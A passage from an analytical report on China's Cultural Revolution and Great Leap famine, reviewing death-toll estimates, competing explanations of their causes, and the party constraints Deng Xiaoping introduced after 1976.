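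Most of the officials who fell were brought down by their own subordinates, not by students and workers. In an interview for Stanford News' *China's Cultural Revolution was a power grab from within the government* (2019), Walder explains that party and government functionaries formed rebel groups and overthrew their superiors, and that widespread revolts by students and workers came later. He considers the Chinese state's centralised structure a major weakness here. One plausible reason is that officials at every level took their cues from Beijing, so once Beijing declared people in authority suspect, a junior official was safer accusing his boss than standing by him.

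In February several marshals and vice-premiers protested angrily to the Cultural Revolution Group about the attacks on veteran officials. Mao took the group's side and threatened the protesters. The Politburo stopped meeting regularly, and the group took over much of its work.

By then Mao had sent in the army with instructions to support the left, and by the end of March soldiers had intervened in 70% of the cities and counties. But every faction claimed to be the left, so whichever one the local commander chose, its rivals resented the army too. Walder concludes that the intervention produced the factional splits and turned them into armed conflicts. In July Mao proposed arming the left. Rebels also took weapons from factories, and parts of China went through more than a year of something close to civil war.

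The fighting became deadliest towards the end, in the places that had gone longest without a government. Walder suspects that each side expected Beijing to impose a settlement soon and wanted to be ahead when it did. There was no neutral force to enforce a ceasefire in the meantime.

Beijing's solution was a new kind of local government, the revolutionary committee, made up of army officers, rebel leaders and a few of the old officials. Only 18% of cities and counties had one at the end of 1967, but more than 91% did by November 1968.

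The new committees then began purges of their own. In a campaign called Cleansing the Class Ranks, mostly in 1968 and 1969, they hunted for spies, traitors and "class enemies". Many of the victims belonged to families that the party had classed as landlords, rich peasants or counter-revolutionaries around the time it took power. As Walder explains in *Civil War in Guangxi*, children inherited these labels, so someone could count as a landlord in 1968 without ever having owned land. Some victims were executed after political trials, and others died under interrogation or by suicide. A second campaign in 1970 killed fewer people but persecuted almost two million, counting only the cases in published local histories.

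### Counting the dead

Chinese counties began publishing new official histories in the 1980s, and many give figures for deaths in the Cultural Revolution. Walder and Su (2003) drew on 1,520 of these histories in *The Cultural Revolution in the Countryside*. They adjusted for shorter accounts reporting fewer casualties, made further assumptions about what the longer accounts left out, and estimated that between 750,000 and 1.5 million people died in rural China.

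Walder's later work added more counties and the cities. His team counted deaths only where a published history gave a number, so they recorded zero for a county whose history described killings without saying how many. The total was 232,799 deaths, which he knew was far too low. To find out how low, he compared the histories with other records, mostly internal party reports, for 103 places. In Guangxi, a region in the far south, the histories included 63% of the deaths in the internal reports. In 17 places elsewhere, they included an average of only 27%. He then made several national estimates.

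| Method | Deaths (millions) |
|---|---|
| Published death rate, leaving out places that reported none, and assuming that histories recorded 27% of deaths | 1.16 |
| Death rate in the unpublished records for 17 places outside Guangxi, applied to all of China | 1.53 |
| Death rate in Guangxi's internal reports, applied to all of China | 2.42 |
| Statistical model of what all the histories would have reported if they were equally thorough, corrected for the deaths that even thorough ones missed | 0.89 to 1.98 |

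Walder treated the Guangxi figure as an upper limit because the region was exceptionally violent. He settled on a range of 1.1 to 1.6 million deaths and suspected the true number was near the top of that range. The weakest part of the calculation is its reliance on 17 places, a tiny sample that may not be typical. Damaging records may be more likely to survive or leak where more people died.

After publishing this range, Walder came across a 1996 article in a Hong Kong magazine about two secret party investigations. The first, in 1982, reportedly found 1.2 million deaths, and a more thorough one in 1987 found 1.7 million. This persuaded him that the real number was close to 1.6 million. The agreement between the sources is encouraging, but they are not fully independent, since some of the local histories used figures from party investigations.

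The Cultural Revolution therefore probably met this report's threshold for a catastrophe, one million deaths, but only barely. Some estimates are much higher. The political scientist R. J. Rummel, for example, arrived at about eight million by adding six million deaths in prison camps, but Walder calls estimates of this kind speculation. Walder's own count covers only deaths from political violence and persecution, so it excludes deaths such as the 160,000 from a meningitis epidemic that, according to Dikötter, travelling Red Guards helped to spread.

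The Red Guards did little of the killing in the Cultural Revolution, though people often picture it as teenagers attacking their teachers. Walder could link 176,226 of the deaths in his sources to a particular kind of event.

| Cause | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Battles between rebel factions | 30,937 | 18% |
| Other rebel violence | 6,109 | 3% |
| Cleansing the Class Ranks | 96,109 | 55% |
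| Other actions by the authorities | 34,269 | 19% |
| Unclear | 8,802 | 5% |

The authorities were responsible for about three-quarters of these deaths, and the party's own investigators reportedly also blamed the rebels for only about a quarter. The compilers of local histories had little reason to exaggerate the government's share, because the official story emphasises the chaos the rebels caused. However, the two groups overlapped. Some rebel leaders had joined the revolutionary committees by 1968, so in some of the killings Walder attributes to the authorities, the winning faction was killing its enemies with the state's help.

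### Daoxian, Guangxi and Inner Mongolia

Between August and October 1967, massacres in and around Daoxian (Dao County), in the southern province of Hunan, killed more than 9,000 people. About half of them lived in the county, which lost more than 1 percent of its 400,000 people in about two months. Ian Johnson's ChinaFile essay *When the Chinese Were Unspeakable* describes the work of Tan Hecheng, a magazine editor who gained access to the findings of an official investigation in 1986 and spent decades writing the history of the killings.

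Rumours had spread that people with bad class labels were arming themselves for an uprising. Committees of party officials in the towns decided to kill them first. Many village officials objected, often because they were related to the victims. Their superiors then sent squads of killers, many of them former criminals, to pressure them. After the first deaths, villagers usually continued the killing without further orders. Officials had whole families killed, including infants, to prevent revenge.

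Zhou Qun, a primary school teacher, had a bad class label because her father had been a traffic policeman under the previous government. A mob threw her, her husband and their three children into a limestone pit with other victims, and after a week she was the only one still alive. The killings ended when the party's leaders sent troops to stop them. Only a tiny fraction of the killers went to prison.

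Guangxi had the highest death toll of any region. Almost 90,000 people died there and another 10,000 disappeared, according to Sutton's *Civil War in Guangxi*, a review of Walder's book of the same name. That is about four deaths per thousand people, twice the national average. The historian Song Yongyi told Radio Free Asia that he had found a higher figure, 150,000, in secret government files (*'People Were Eaten by The Revolutionary Masses'*).

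The conflict lasted unusually long in Guangxi because of the Vietnam War. Beijing kept the region's party chief, Wei Guoqing, in office because he had close ties with North Vietnam's leaders, while the Cultural Revolution Group backed April 22, a rebel faction that wanted him out. Beijing finally sided with Wei after his administration reported that April 22 was involved in an anti-communist plot run from Taiwan. There was no such plot, but on 3 July 1968 the central leadership authorised the region to crush the rebels by force. Most of the victims died in the countryside that summer, and many had nothing to do with either faction.

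Scholars disagree about how far the authorities controlled this killing. The sociologist Yang Su, Walder's co-author on the 2003 study, argues that official talk of class enemies set off violence between neighbours, which then ran out of control in remote villages. Walder (2021), in *Anatomy of a Regional Civil War*, argues that village militias killed people as part of a campaign that the authorities directed, and compares it to the Indonesian army's massacres of communists in 1965. He found more deaths where the party and state were more firmly established, the opposite of what one would expect if the violence came from a lack of control.

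Sutton finds Walder's case convincing overall but too simple, because many villagers took part eagerly and some militias went further than their superiors intended or copied what was happening nearby. In both accounts, the killers believed they had permission from above. If Walder is right, they also depended on a chain of command that someone could in principle have broken.

From 1968, the army general who ran Inner Mongolia's revolutionary committee had people tortured into confessing that they belonged to a secret Mongol separatist party, which had dissolved some twenty years earlier. Beijing halted the purge in May 1969. The official death toll is 16,222. *中国文化大革命期におけるモンゴル人ジェノサイドの実態* (2017), a study from Shizuoka University in Japan, puts the region's Mongol population in 1966 at slightly under 1.5 million and argues that the purge was genocide. If nearly all the dead were Mongols, then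 even by the official figure about one Mongol in ninety died.

### The persecuted and the unschooled

Walder estimates that for every person who died, another 19 were imprisoned, beaten, interrogated, evicted from their homes, or otherwise harmed. His national total is 22 to 30 million victims, or 3% to 4% of the population. Walder and Su had earlier estimated 36 million in the countryside alone, so the margin of error is wide. Educated professionals and party officials were probably the most likely to be victims. A political verdict could affect someone for years and damage the whole family's prospects. Walder thinks that well over 100 million people were victims or had a close relative who was.

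Schools and universities stopped teaching in 1966. Most schools reopened within a few years, but universities admitted hardly any students until the early 1970s, and then chose them mainly on political grounds. The government also sent more than 10 million young people from the cities to live and work in the countryside. In Gwern's summary of Dikötter, many middle-school pupils could not write their own names or do simple sums. The damage was worst in the cities and in higher education, but in the villages more children were attending school by 1976 than ten years earlier.

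### How it differed from the famine

The famine killed at least eleven times as many people as the Cultural Revolution, comparing the lowest of the demographers' estimates for the famine (18 million) with Walder's highest for the Cultural Revolution. But the Cultural Revolution's victims died because someone had picked them out, usually for their family background or politics, while hardly anyone in 1959 set out to starve a particular village.

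The party also played a different role in each disaster. During the famine, the party organisation was intact, and its obedience was a large part of the problem, since officials kept collecting grain that the villages could not spare. In 1966 Mao set out to break that organisation. In October 1968 the Central Committee expelled Liu Shaoqi from the party and dismissed him as head of state, and he died in custody a year later. Deng Xiaoping spent several years in internal exile. Mao's most obedient officials did far more harm than his rebels, and the worst killing of the Cultural Revolution began once local governments had been restored and could organise it. A leader seems to need a working state to do harm on this scale.

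Most of those who starved in the famine were peasants, whom the leaders in Beijing rarely met, but the Cultural Revolution ruined the leaders' own careers and families. The survivors who later returned to power, Deng above all, so had personal reasons to prevent another one.

### How it ended

The Cultural Revolution wound down in stages. In the summer of 1968, Mao lost patience with the Red Guards and sent soldiers and teams of workers to take control of the universities. The factions broke up and the fighting ended, but this left the new authorities free to carry out their purges. Restoring order killed several times as many people as the disorder had.

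In 1969 the party named Lin Biao, the defence minister, as Mao's successor. In September 1971 Lin fled the country after an apparent plot against Mao, and his plane crashed in Mongolia, killing everyone on board. The army's political influence then declined, and Mao brought back some of the officials he had purged, including Deng. Many Chinese people began to doubt a movement whose second-in-command was, by the party's own account, a traitor.

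Mao still would not let anyone repudiate the Cultural Revolution. Jiang Qing and her allies ran new campaigns from 1973 on, and in April 1976 Mao approved a second purge of Deng. Dong and Walder's *A Decade of Upheaval* found that political conflict in one rural county lasted until Mao died. Peking Review (1976) still assured readers that without the Cultural Revolution, capitalism would soon have returned to China.

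Mao died on 9 September 1976. Jiang Qing and three other radicals, later known as the Gang of Four, had seats on the Politburo, control of the press and armed supporters in the Shanghai militia. Many of their colleagues had loathed them for years but could not remove them while Mao protected them. Hua Guofeng, Mao's chosen successor, planned their arrest with Ye Jianying, a veteran marshal, and Wang Dongxing, who commanded the leadership's bodyguards. On 6 October Hua called three of the four to a meeting, where the guards arrested each as he arrived. Other guards arrested Jiang Qing at home. The gang's supporters in Shanghai prepared an armed revolt but never launched it.

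Hua Guofeng and his allies arrested the Gang of Four 27 days after Mao died. Some of Mao's colleagues had tried to end the Cultural Revolution during the previous ten years, but none had succeeded. The Politburo approved the arrests only afterwards, so the plotters relied less on formal party procedures than on armed men who would follow their orders. AI might one day remove the need for such men. Hua declared the Cultural Revolution over in August 1977, and that December China held its first national university entrance examination since 1965.

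## Whether ideology was the cause

The famine eased only after Mao agreed to a retreat, and the radicals behind the Cultural Revolution fell within a month of his death. This timing points to Mao, but it does not show whether the damage came from his beliefs or from the fact that nobody could overrule him. His orders also reached the villages through thousands of officials who had motives of their own. The cause affects what anyone can predict from the disasters, because China has outgrown some possible causes but not others.

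### Five explanations

A policy is ideologically driven if leaders chose it because of a doctrine, despite available evidence of harm. This means that a leader with the same power and information, but without the doctrine, would have chosen differently. The available evidence includes what the leader could have learned if he had not punished the people who would have reported it.

By this definition, the launch of the Leap in 1958 is a doubtful case. Mao expected collective farms to be far more productive than family farms. *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) traces this belief to Soviet economic doctrine. The belief did not look absurd at the time, because harvests had grown as the party collectivised the countryside between 1953 and 1957. The relaunch after the Lushan meeting in 1959 is a much clearer case, because Mao had known for months that the Leap was killing people. By the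 official death rates, more than three-quarters of the excess deaths between 1958 and 1961 came after the relaunch, in 1960 and 1961.

Four other explanations compete with ideology, and each predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Within China | Over time |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | More deaths where officials carried out the doctrine most fully | Leaders continue the policy after they learn of the harm |
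| Personal rule | No particular pattern, since every province had the same ruler | Disaster comes when colleagues can no longer refuse the leader |
| Career incentives | More deaths where local leaders had most to gain or fear from Beijing | Disaster follows promotions for zeal and purges of the cautious |
| Bad information | Beijing takes grain from starving provinces while officials there try to help | Relief begins once the truth reaches the top |
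| Poverty and bad weather | More deaths in poor places where the harvest failed | Similar weather causes famine in other years too |

These causes can reinforce one another, as when an official who exaggerates a harvest to protect his career also misinforms the leader. Weather and harvest reports had little to do with the Cultural Revolution, so the tests that follow mostly concern the famine.

### Weather and poverty

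The weather was bad during the famine. *On the Causes of China's Agricultural Crisis and the Great Leap Famine*, a 1998 review by Lin and Yang, reports that natural disasters hit about 15% of China's sown area in an average year from 1959 to 1961, twice the share in the previous three years. But disasters also hit 13% in 1962 and 1963, when harvests were recovering and the death rate fell to 10 per thousand, lower than before the Great Leap Forward.

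An and colleagues used provincial records to estimate how much each of several causes reduced the grain harvest. They blamed 52% of the fall on excessive procurement, which left farmers too hungry to work properly the next year, and 29% on moving workers and other resources out of farming. Communal kitchens accounted for 17.5% and weather for 16%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because greater use of modern inputs made up for part of the loss.)

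These shares depend heavily on the method. The published version of Li and Yang's study, *The Great Leap Forward*, lowered the combined share of procurement and diverted resources from 80% to 61%. Still, other researchers also rank weather behind policy. The economist Y. Y. Kueh attributed barely 20% of the fall in output in 1960 and 1961 to weather. *Three parts natural, seven parts man-made* (Houser, Sands and Xiao, 2009) used provincial population data and found that weather was also important, mainly where it was extremely wet.

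Bramall points out in *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962* that provincial averages can hide bad weather. Sichuan's average rainfall looks normal for the famine years only because floods in the west offset drought in the east. Bramall avoided this problem by collecting readings from more than 20 weather stations, and he still concluded that weather played only a minor part in the famine.

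Poverty mattered more. By Bramall's figures, villagers in Sichuan had about 197 kg of grain each in 1957, slightly less than the 200 kg or so they needed to live on. By 1959 they had 133 kg. Even if the state had taken only its 1957 share, they would have had 155 kg, and many would still have starved. This contradicts Meng and colleagues, who argue that the countryside as a whole kept enough grain, but they left Sichuan out of their sample and assumed that people could survive on less than half of Bramall's 200 kg. Whoever is right about how much grain people needed, villagers this poor had nothing to spare when the government made a mistake. But poverty does not explain why they died in 1960 and not in 1956, when they were about as poor.

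### Zeal, ambition and fear

City residents had a legal right to a grain ration, while farmers got whatever the state left them. Lin and Yang (2000), in *Food Availability, Entitlements and the Chinese Famine of 1959-61*, tested how much this urban bias contributed to the deaths. They compared 28 provinces from 1954 to 1966, using the rural share of the population to measure how many people had no right to a ration. Both this share and grain output per head explained differences in death rates during the famine, but neither did in normal years. In their 1998 summary of the results, a 10% larger rural share raised a province's death rate by 6.4%, and a 10% drop in grain per head raised it by 4.7%.

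The rural share is a crude measure, because very rural provinces may have coped worse with a crisis for other reasons, such as poor roads. The result also fits more than one motive. A government might feed its cities first because its doctrine gives priority to industry, or because it fears hungry crowds in the capital more than hungry villages.

Dali Yang, a political scientist (not the Yang of Lin and Yang), looked for the effect of radicalism more directly, using the share of villagers who ate in communal kitchens as his measure. In his 24 provinces, the share ranged from 17% to 98%, and provinces with higher shares had worse famines. He thought the free meals were themselves a crucial cause, because nobody had a reason to eat sparingly and the grain ran out. Communal eating was also more common in provinces where party members were scarcer. His explanation was that people who hoped to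 join the party were proving their loyalty.

Lin and Yang doubt this explanation. Party members made up only 0.7% to 3.1% of the population in any province, so differences in their numbers could hardly explain how many people ate in the communal kitchens. They suspect the difference came from provincial leaders. The communists had conquered the south last and sent northerners to run it, and these men tended to follow Beijing closely. A leader who pushed people into communal kitchens probably also shipped out more grain, so nobody can tell from these figures how many deaths the kitchens caused. Sichuan's government organised 5 million people to transport grain for export, under a slogan that put the centre first and the province second. Guangdong and Jilin managed to reduce the grain they sent away, and their death rates rose much less.

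The kitchens are unlikely to have started the famine in 1958, although other researchers have claimed that they did. Most kitchens opened that October or November, just as the harvest came in, and death rates fell that year in 16 of the 28 provinces.

More people died in provinces with radical leaders, who may have believed in the Leap or may have wanted promotion. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) argued that promotion was the motive. They compared provinces run by full members of the Central Committee with provinces run by alternate members. An alternate could hope to become a full member, with much greater status and privileges, but a full member had little chance of reaching the Politburo. By their measure of excess procurement, provinces under alternates gave up about 3% more grain, and their excess death rate was 1.1 per thousand higher. They calculated that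 rank alone could explain 17% of the excess death rate.

Many later writers cite these numbers, but they are no longer safe to rely on. The American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warns that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable. The original data are unavailable.

*The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) compared only those full members and alternates who ranked close to the line between the two groups, and so should have been alike in other ways. The difference in procurement between them was three times the average difference. But China had fewer than 30 provinces, so only a handful of their leaders can have ranked near the line.

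The evidence for fear is better than the evidence for ambition. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) uses local histories to count the victims of the 1957 Anti-Rightist Campaign in 1,389 counties. The average county had 180 victims, and many of them worked for the government. Before the Leap, trends in grain collection and death rates were similar in heavily and lightly purged counties. During the Leap, officials in heavily purged counties exaggerated harvests more, and villagers there were more likely to be left with less than 165 kg of grain each.

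He and Wu estimate that an increase in a county's purge victims from 55 to 226 raised its death rate in a famine year from 26 to 28 per thousand. They found no sign that the purge had led to more turnover among county party secretaries, so the death rate probably rose because frightened officials changed their behaviour. Two deaths per thousand is a small part of the total increase. However, a comparison between counties misses the effect of any fear that officials felt everywhere, and Mao had given all of them reason to be afraid.

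Liu and Zhou (2022), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, found a much larger effect from the targets that Beijing set. From 1958 the central government gave most counties grain yield targets based on their location. Counties on either side of a dividing line had similar land and weather but different targets, all of them unrealistic. Where the target was higher, the state took too much grain and more people died. Raising the target by one standard deviation raised the 1960 death rate by 18 per thousand, more than the whole increase in the national rate since 1957.

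That figure may not hold for counties far from a dividing line. But local officials' ambitions and fears should not change abruptly at such a line, so Liu and Zhou provide good evidence that orders from Beijing killed people. This evidence does not explain why Beijing chose those targets.

Bramall came to nearly the opposite conclusion about Sichuan. He reasoned that if orders from above had been decisive, fertile counties with good transport should have suffered most, because the state could most easily take their grain, and remote mountain counties should have suffered least. He found almost no pattern and concluded that the response of each county's officials was decisive. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because unreliable death records would also hide a pattern. Bramall also agrees that zealotry at the party centre contributed significantly to the death toll. County officials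 could influence how deadly the campaign was, but they had not started it.

### What Beijing knew

Fan and colleagues inferred what each level of government knew from what it did with grain. Beijing decided how much grain left each province. Provincial officials decided how much of the procured grain to sell back to villages in need, and after a 1958 rule change Beijing mostly could not see those sales. If Beijing had known where people were starving and wanted to help, it would have taken less grain from those provinces, but it did not do this systematically until 1961. Officials in the worst-hit provinces were already selling back more grain in 1959, so they evidently knew.

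This reasoning has a gap, because a government that knew about the deaths but cared more about cities and exports would have moved the grain in the same way. China exported 4.2 million tons of grain in 1959, a record for the 1950s and 1960s, and another 2.7 million tons in 1960.

Bad information was a real cause of the famine, but Mao was largely responsible for it, because he believed in miraculous harvests and punished officials who did not report them. All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues have figures exaggerated their 1958 harvest, by between 13% (Jilin) and 308% (Shandong). In the economic theory they work from, a sensible boss knows that subordinates say what he wants to hear, so he discounts their reports. Mao discounted the harvest reports far too little, and Fan and colleagues suggest this was wishful thinking.

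### The same party in other years

Mao's doctrine and his power reached every province, so comparing provinces with one another cannot reveal much about either. Comparing years is more useful.

The same party governed China with the same basic doctrine from 1953 to 1957 and from 1962 to 1965, and there was no mass famine in either period. The state also took grain from the villages at fixed prices in those years. Communist doctrine was therefore not enough to cause a famine, even in a very poor country.

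Mao had been in a hurry for years, but in 1958 his colleagues stopped resisting him. In 1953 he had proposed moving China to socialism in three years instead of the planned fifteen. Premier Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who managed economic planning together, wanted to go more slowly, and in 1956 Zhou argued with Mao about it. At a series of conferences in 1958, Mao attacked both men as "rightist" conservatives until they openly confessed their mistakes. Pan Fusheng, the cautious leader of Henan province, lost his post, while Ke Qingshi, an enthusiast, got a seat on the Politburo.

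After the famine, Mao left daily government to Liu Shaoqi and Deng Xiaoping, and there was no second Great Leap Forward. But he had not given up his beliefs, and in 1966 he launched the Cultural Revolution. For the next ten years he again had the power to impose his doctrine. The state kept its grain quotas fairly low during that time, and China had no famine.

Personal rule looks like the main cause in this history, but this is the history of only one man in one country. The dates alone cannot separate the effect of personal rule from that of ideology, because the party's programme became more radical in the same months that Mao became impossible to refuse.

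### Liu Shaoqi or Chen Yun in Mao's place

The World Peace Foundation attributes the policies behind the famine to one man's decision. If that is right, another leader with Mao's powers would have acted differently.

Liu shared Mao's long-term goals, but according to the encyclopedia article *Great Leap Forward*, he and other moderates wanted to put off collective farming until Chinese industry could supply the machinery for it. Chen had opposed the rush to industrialise in 1956. Under either man, the state would still have taken grain from poor villages to pay for factories, and a bad harvest might still have killed people. But Chen was a cautious planner, and it seems very unlikely that he would have sent farmers away from a ripe crop to melt down their cooking pots.

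Liu is a harder case, because he supported the Leap until April 1961. Perhaps he believed in it, or perhaps he went along because he had seen what happened to Zhou, Chen and Peng Dehuai. Nobody can know what he would have done without Mao above him, but a Leap under Liu would probably have ended earlier, since one visit to his home village was enough to change his mind.

The party's doctrine probably would not have killed tens of millions of people without Mao. The famine required both his impatient version of that doctrine and a system in which nobody could say no to him.

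### Ideological fanaticism

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives beliefs a larger role. The essay describes a fanatic as someone who is completely certain of a doctrine, divides the world into good and evil, and will accept or inflict enormous suffering for the cause. Ideology can also drive policy without fanaticism of this kind. A bureaucrat who hates nobody can keep a harmful policy going because the doctrine requires it.

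Mao fits the description well in 1966, when he saw hidden enemies in every office. He fits it less neatly during the Leap. His attempts to curb its abuses early in 1959 suggest some doubt about the methods, if not the goal, but after Peng's letter he treated doubt as the work of rightist enemies. The essay's ranking of atrocities leaves out the famine, though one of its writers says in the comments that fanatical zeal clearly drove the Leap.

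One of several objections from readers was that the ranking is circular, because it includes only deliberate killing and then finds fanatics behind most of it. The reply was that people also kill deliberately for land, resources or personal power, and that two of the ten worst cases did not involve fanaticism. This answers the objection, but the ranking is still not a guide to accidental disasters.

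Another reader argued that the essay focuses too much on beliefs. Stalin, Hitler and Mao had all destroyed their victims' means of stopping them, the reader said, so keeping rulers accountable is better than deciding whose ideology counts as fanatical. The Chinese evidence mostly supports this reader, since Mao's beliefs did far less harm while his colleagues could still resist him. A defender of the essay could reply that Marxism-Leninism itself removes accountability, because concentrating power in one party and suppressing class enemies are central to it. But the same doctrine was compatible with the more collective leadership of the early 1960s.

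A sociologist from Indonesia made a different criticism, warning that the most dangerous ideologies may look like common sense. In 1965 and 1966, an anti-communist purge in Indonesia killed between 500,000 and a million people, with encouragement from Western governments that saw themselves as defenders of freedom. One of the essay's writers blamed fanatical anti-communism and said liberal governments had betrayed their own principles. Other readers thought this was too convenient, since communists make the same excuse for Stalin.

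They have a point, and it applies to famines too. People on the essay's side concede that laissez-faire doctrine probably contributed to famines in British India. The Great Leap Forward had yield targets, planning figures and a theory of how closely to plant rice, so someone watching only for wild slogans could have mistaken parts of it for science.

### Mistakes as evidence

Bramall describes a long-running dispute among historians over whether the Leap was a "tragedy of good intentions" or the work of a malevolent party-state. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant claimed that the Leap is not a reasonable basis for predicting abuse or tragedy, because Mao meant well and governments make fewer mistakes as they gain knowledge and capacity. Another answered that a government that has done great harm by accident is more likely to do so again, and that the harm is what counts. The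 first participant conceded that the Leap was at least marginal evidence. Someone else doubted that mistakes have become rarer over time.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives more weight to intention. It argues that advanced technology could end accidental deaths from hunger and disease, but that people who want to do harm will use it to do more harm.

I think the dispute becomes easier if the Leap is split into two mistakes.

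In 1958 Mao believed false things about farming and steel. Governments make fewer such mistakes as they learn more, and no Chinese leader is likely to repeat his methods of planting rice. In 1959 Mao punished a minister who told him that the policy was failing, and then carried on with it. Better knowledge of farming would not have prevented that, and a leader who punishes people for reporting failure could persist with a failing policy in any area.

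The second mistake resembles drunk driving. A drunk driver doesn't want to hurt anyone, but he is more likely than a sober one to kill somebody, whatever car he drives. Similarly, a well-meant disaster can be good evidence of future disasters if it came from the way a leader treats bad news. It is weaker evidence that a government will kill people on purpose. The Cultural Revolution, in which the authorities did most of the killing, is more relevant to that risk.

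### What could happen again in a rich country

A rich country is very unlikely to repeat the famine. In 1959 about four-fifths of Chinese people worked in farming, and the communes had left them nothing to fall back on when the harvest failed. A rich country can buy grain abroad, as China began to do in 1961, and its people can survive a bad harvest by paying more for food. Short of a war or a blockade, poverty, bad weather and the system of grain quotas are no longer plausible causes of such a famine.

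This considerably weakens the argument from Mao's record, because most of the deaths came from the famine, and without it the argument rests on only the much smaller of the two catastrophes.

The other causes do not depend on poverty. Officials in rich countries also want promotion, fear for their jobs, and can hide failures from a boss who punishes bad news. A leader can believe in a doctrine however rich the country is. Personal rule is the most worrying of these causes because it allowed Mao to turn the errors of 1958 into the mass deaths of 1960, and because the Cultural Revolution also required it but did not require a food shortage. To kill as many people as the famine did, though, the leader of a rich country would have to make a mistake in something else that everyone's life depends on, such as the handling of a war or an epidemic.

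Wealth could also make such a mistake last longer. Mao retreated partly because starving villagers could not keep feeding the cities. A richer government can pay for a failing policy for many more years.

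## The constraints built after 1976

By 1980 Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, was the most powerful man in China. That August he told his colleagues how he thought Mao had been able to do so much harm. Over the next few years the party adopted rules and customs meant to prevent a repeat, and China has had no catastrophe on that scale since. It is unclear how much credit the rules deserve, partly because Deng himself often ignored them.

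### Deng's diagnosis

In *On the Reform of the System of Party and State Leadership*, a speech to an enlarged meeting of the Politburo on 18 August 1980, Deng explained how rule by the party had become rule by one person. He said that the party had gathered all power into its committees in the name of central leadership, and that the committees had then left decisions to their secretaries, above all the first secretary. Committees seldom voted. Officials stayed in their posts indefinitely because the party had no proper rules for retiring or dismissing them.

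He dated the breakdown to 1958, when Mao turned on the colleagues who had opposed rushing economic development, and to the campaign that followed the Lushan Conference in 1959. These were also the turning points in the famine.

Deng blamed institutions more than Mao's character. He argued that good institutions could restrain bad people, while bad ones could push good people in the wrong direction, as had happened even to a man as great as Mao. He recalled Mao's remark that Stalin's abuses of the law would have been impossible in Britain, France or the United States, and said that Mao had understood the problem but had not solved it in China. Deng warned that the old problems could return if the party kept the old system.

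If Deng was right, any leader in Mao's position would be dangerous. Blaming the system was also convenient, since it let Deng reject much of what Mao had done without condemning Mao.

Deng's remedies were mostly internal to the party. Party committees would decide by majority vote, and the secretary would have one vote like everyone else. Nobody would hold an office indefinitely, and the party would stop doing the government's work. He also said that citizens should have the right to expose and remove officials who abused their positions. But he did not propose independent courts, a free press or competitive elections, the institutions that would have stopped a Stalin in Britain. He said the reform was meant to strengthen the party's leadership.

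### The verdict on Mao

The party also had to decide what to say about Mao. It did so in June 1981, when the Central Committee adopted a historical resolution, a formal judgement on the party's past. Deng and Hu Yaobang supervised the writing, and some 4,000 officials discussed a draft in October 1980.

In the resolution, the Chinese Communist Party condemned the Cultural Revolution outright and held Mao chiefly responsible for it. The Party said that the Cultural Revolution had caused the heaviest losses since 1949, that its theories were wrong, and that the "bourgeois headquarters" supposedly led by Liu Shaoqi and Deng "simply did not exist".

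The party judged the Great Leap Forward less harshly. It blamed inflated targets, boastfulness, and the impatience of Mao and many other leaders. It admitted that the attack on Peng Dehuai was entirely wrong and had cut short the effort to correct mistakes. But it described the result only as economic difficulties that caused "serious losses to our country and people", without mentioning that anyone had starved.

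It even defended the Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957 as "entirely correct and necessary", while conceding that officials had labelled too many people as rightists. Shortly before the famine, officials had learned from that campaign, which Deng helped to run, to keep bad news to themselves. So the party regretted silencing Peng but still accepted the principle of silencing people who attacked its rule.

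*Remarks On Successive Drafts of the “Resolution On Certain Questions”* (1981) records Deng's reasons for protecting Mao's standing. He rejected an early draft partly because its tone was too depressing. He told the drafters that exaggerating Mao's mistakes would discredit the party and the state. He thought that neither old workers nor peasants who had received land after the revolution would accept a resolution that did not give Mao his due.

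Deng also insisted on sharing the blame. Mao got carried away in 1958, he said, but "didn't the rest of us go along with him?" He said that he, Liu and Zhou Enlai had not objected to the Leap, and that Chen Yun had said nothing. Deng later admitted how hard it had been to object.

The drafters solved the problem by separating Mao from his own doctrine. They defined "Mao Zedong Thought" as the correct ideas that Mao and his colleagues had developed together, and treated his late mistakes as departures from it. They could then call his merits primary and his errors secondary. This let the party abandon most of Mao's policies while keeping his portrait on Tiananmen Gate. It also left his authority intact for any later leader who wanted to use it.

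Suettinger (2017), in *Negotiating History*, argues that Deng also used his control over the verdict on Mao to supplant Hua Guofeng, Mao's chosen successor. Deng's remarks support this. He told colleagues that they had to criticise Hua by name because otherwise there would be no apparent reason to change his post. The meeting that adopted the resolution also replaced Hua with Hu Yaobang as party chairman.

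Even so, the drafters were frank about why nobody had stopped Mao. They wrote that the party had either failed to turn democratic procedures into law or passed laws that "lacked due authority". This, they said, had made it hard to prevent the Cultural Revolution or to halt it once it had begun.

### Nine constraints

Some of the reforms were laws, some were party rules, and others were customs that no document required.

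| Constraint | Form | Mao-era failure behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on inner-party life (1980) | Party rule | Leaders decided alone and punished colleagues who disagreed |
| Ban on personality cults | Party rule | Officials treated Mao's words as beyond question |
| Two-term limit on the presidency (1982) | Law, in the state constitution | Leaders stayed in office for life |
| Retirement ages | Written rules for most officials, custom for the top leaders | Old leaders never made way for younger ones |
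| Collective leadership | Party rule, in the party constitution | Mao overruled or bypassed the Politburo |
| Division of party from government | Party policy | Party secretaries ran farms and factories they did not understand |
| Planned succession | Custom | Mao's first two heirs fell, and the third had to arrest his rivals |
| End of mass campaigns | Party policy, with a change to the state constitution | Mao used crowds to bypass or attack officials |
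| Household farming and markets | Party policy, later law | Peasants had no food of their own when the state made a mistake |

The February 1980 rules on inner-party life required committees to follow the majority and members to speak the truth, and forbade secretaries to act on the principle of "what I say goes". They also banned birthday celebrations for leaders, monuments to living leaders and streets named after any leader. Compliance with these bans was unusually easy to check. The party's newspaper soon complained about plans for memorials to Zhou Enlai and Liu Shaoqi, according to The Press' *China halts Mao personality* (1980), and no cult like Mao's grew up around Deng, Jiang Zemin or Hu Jintao.

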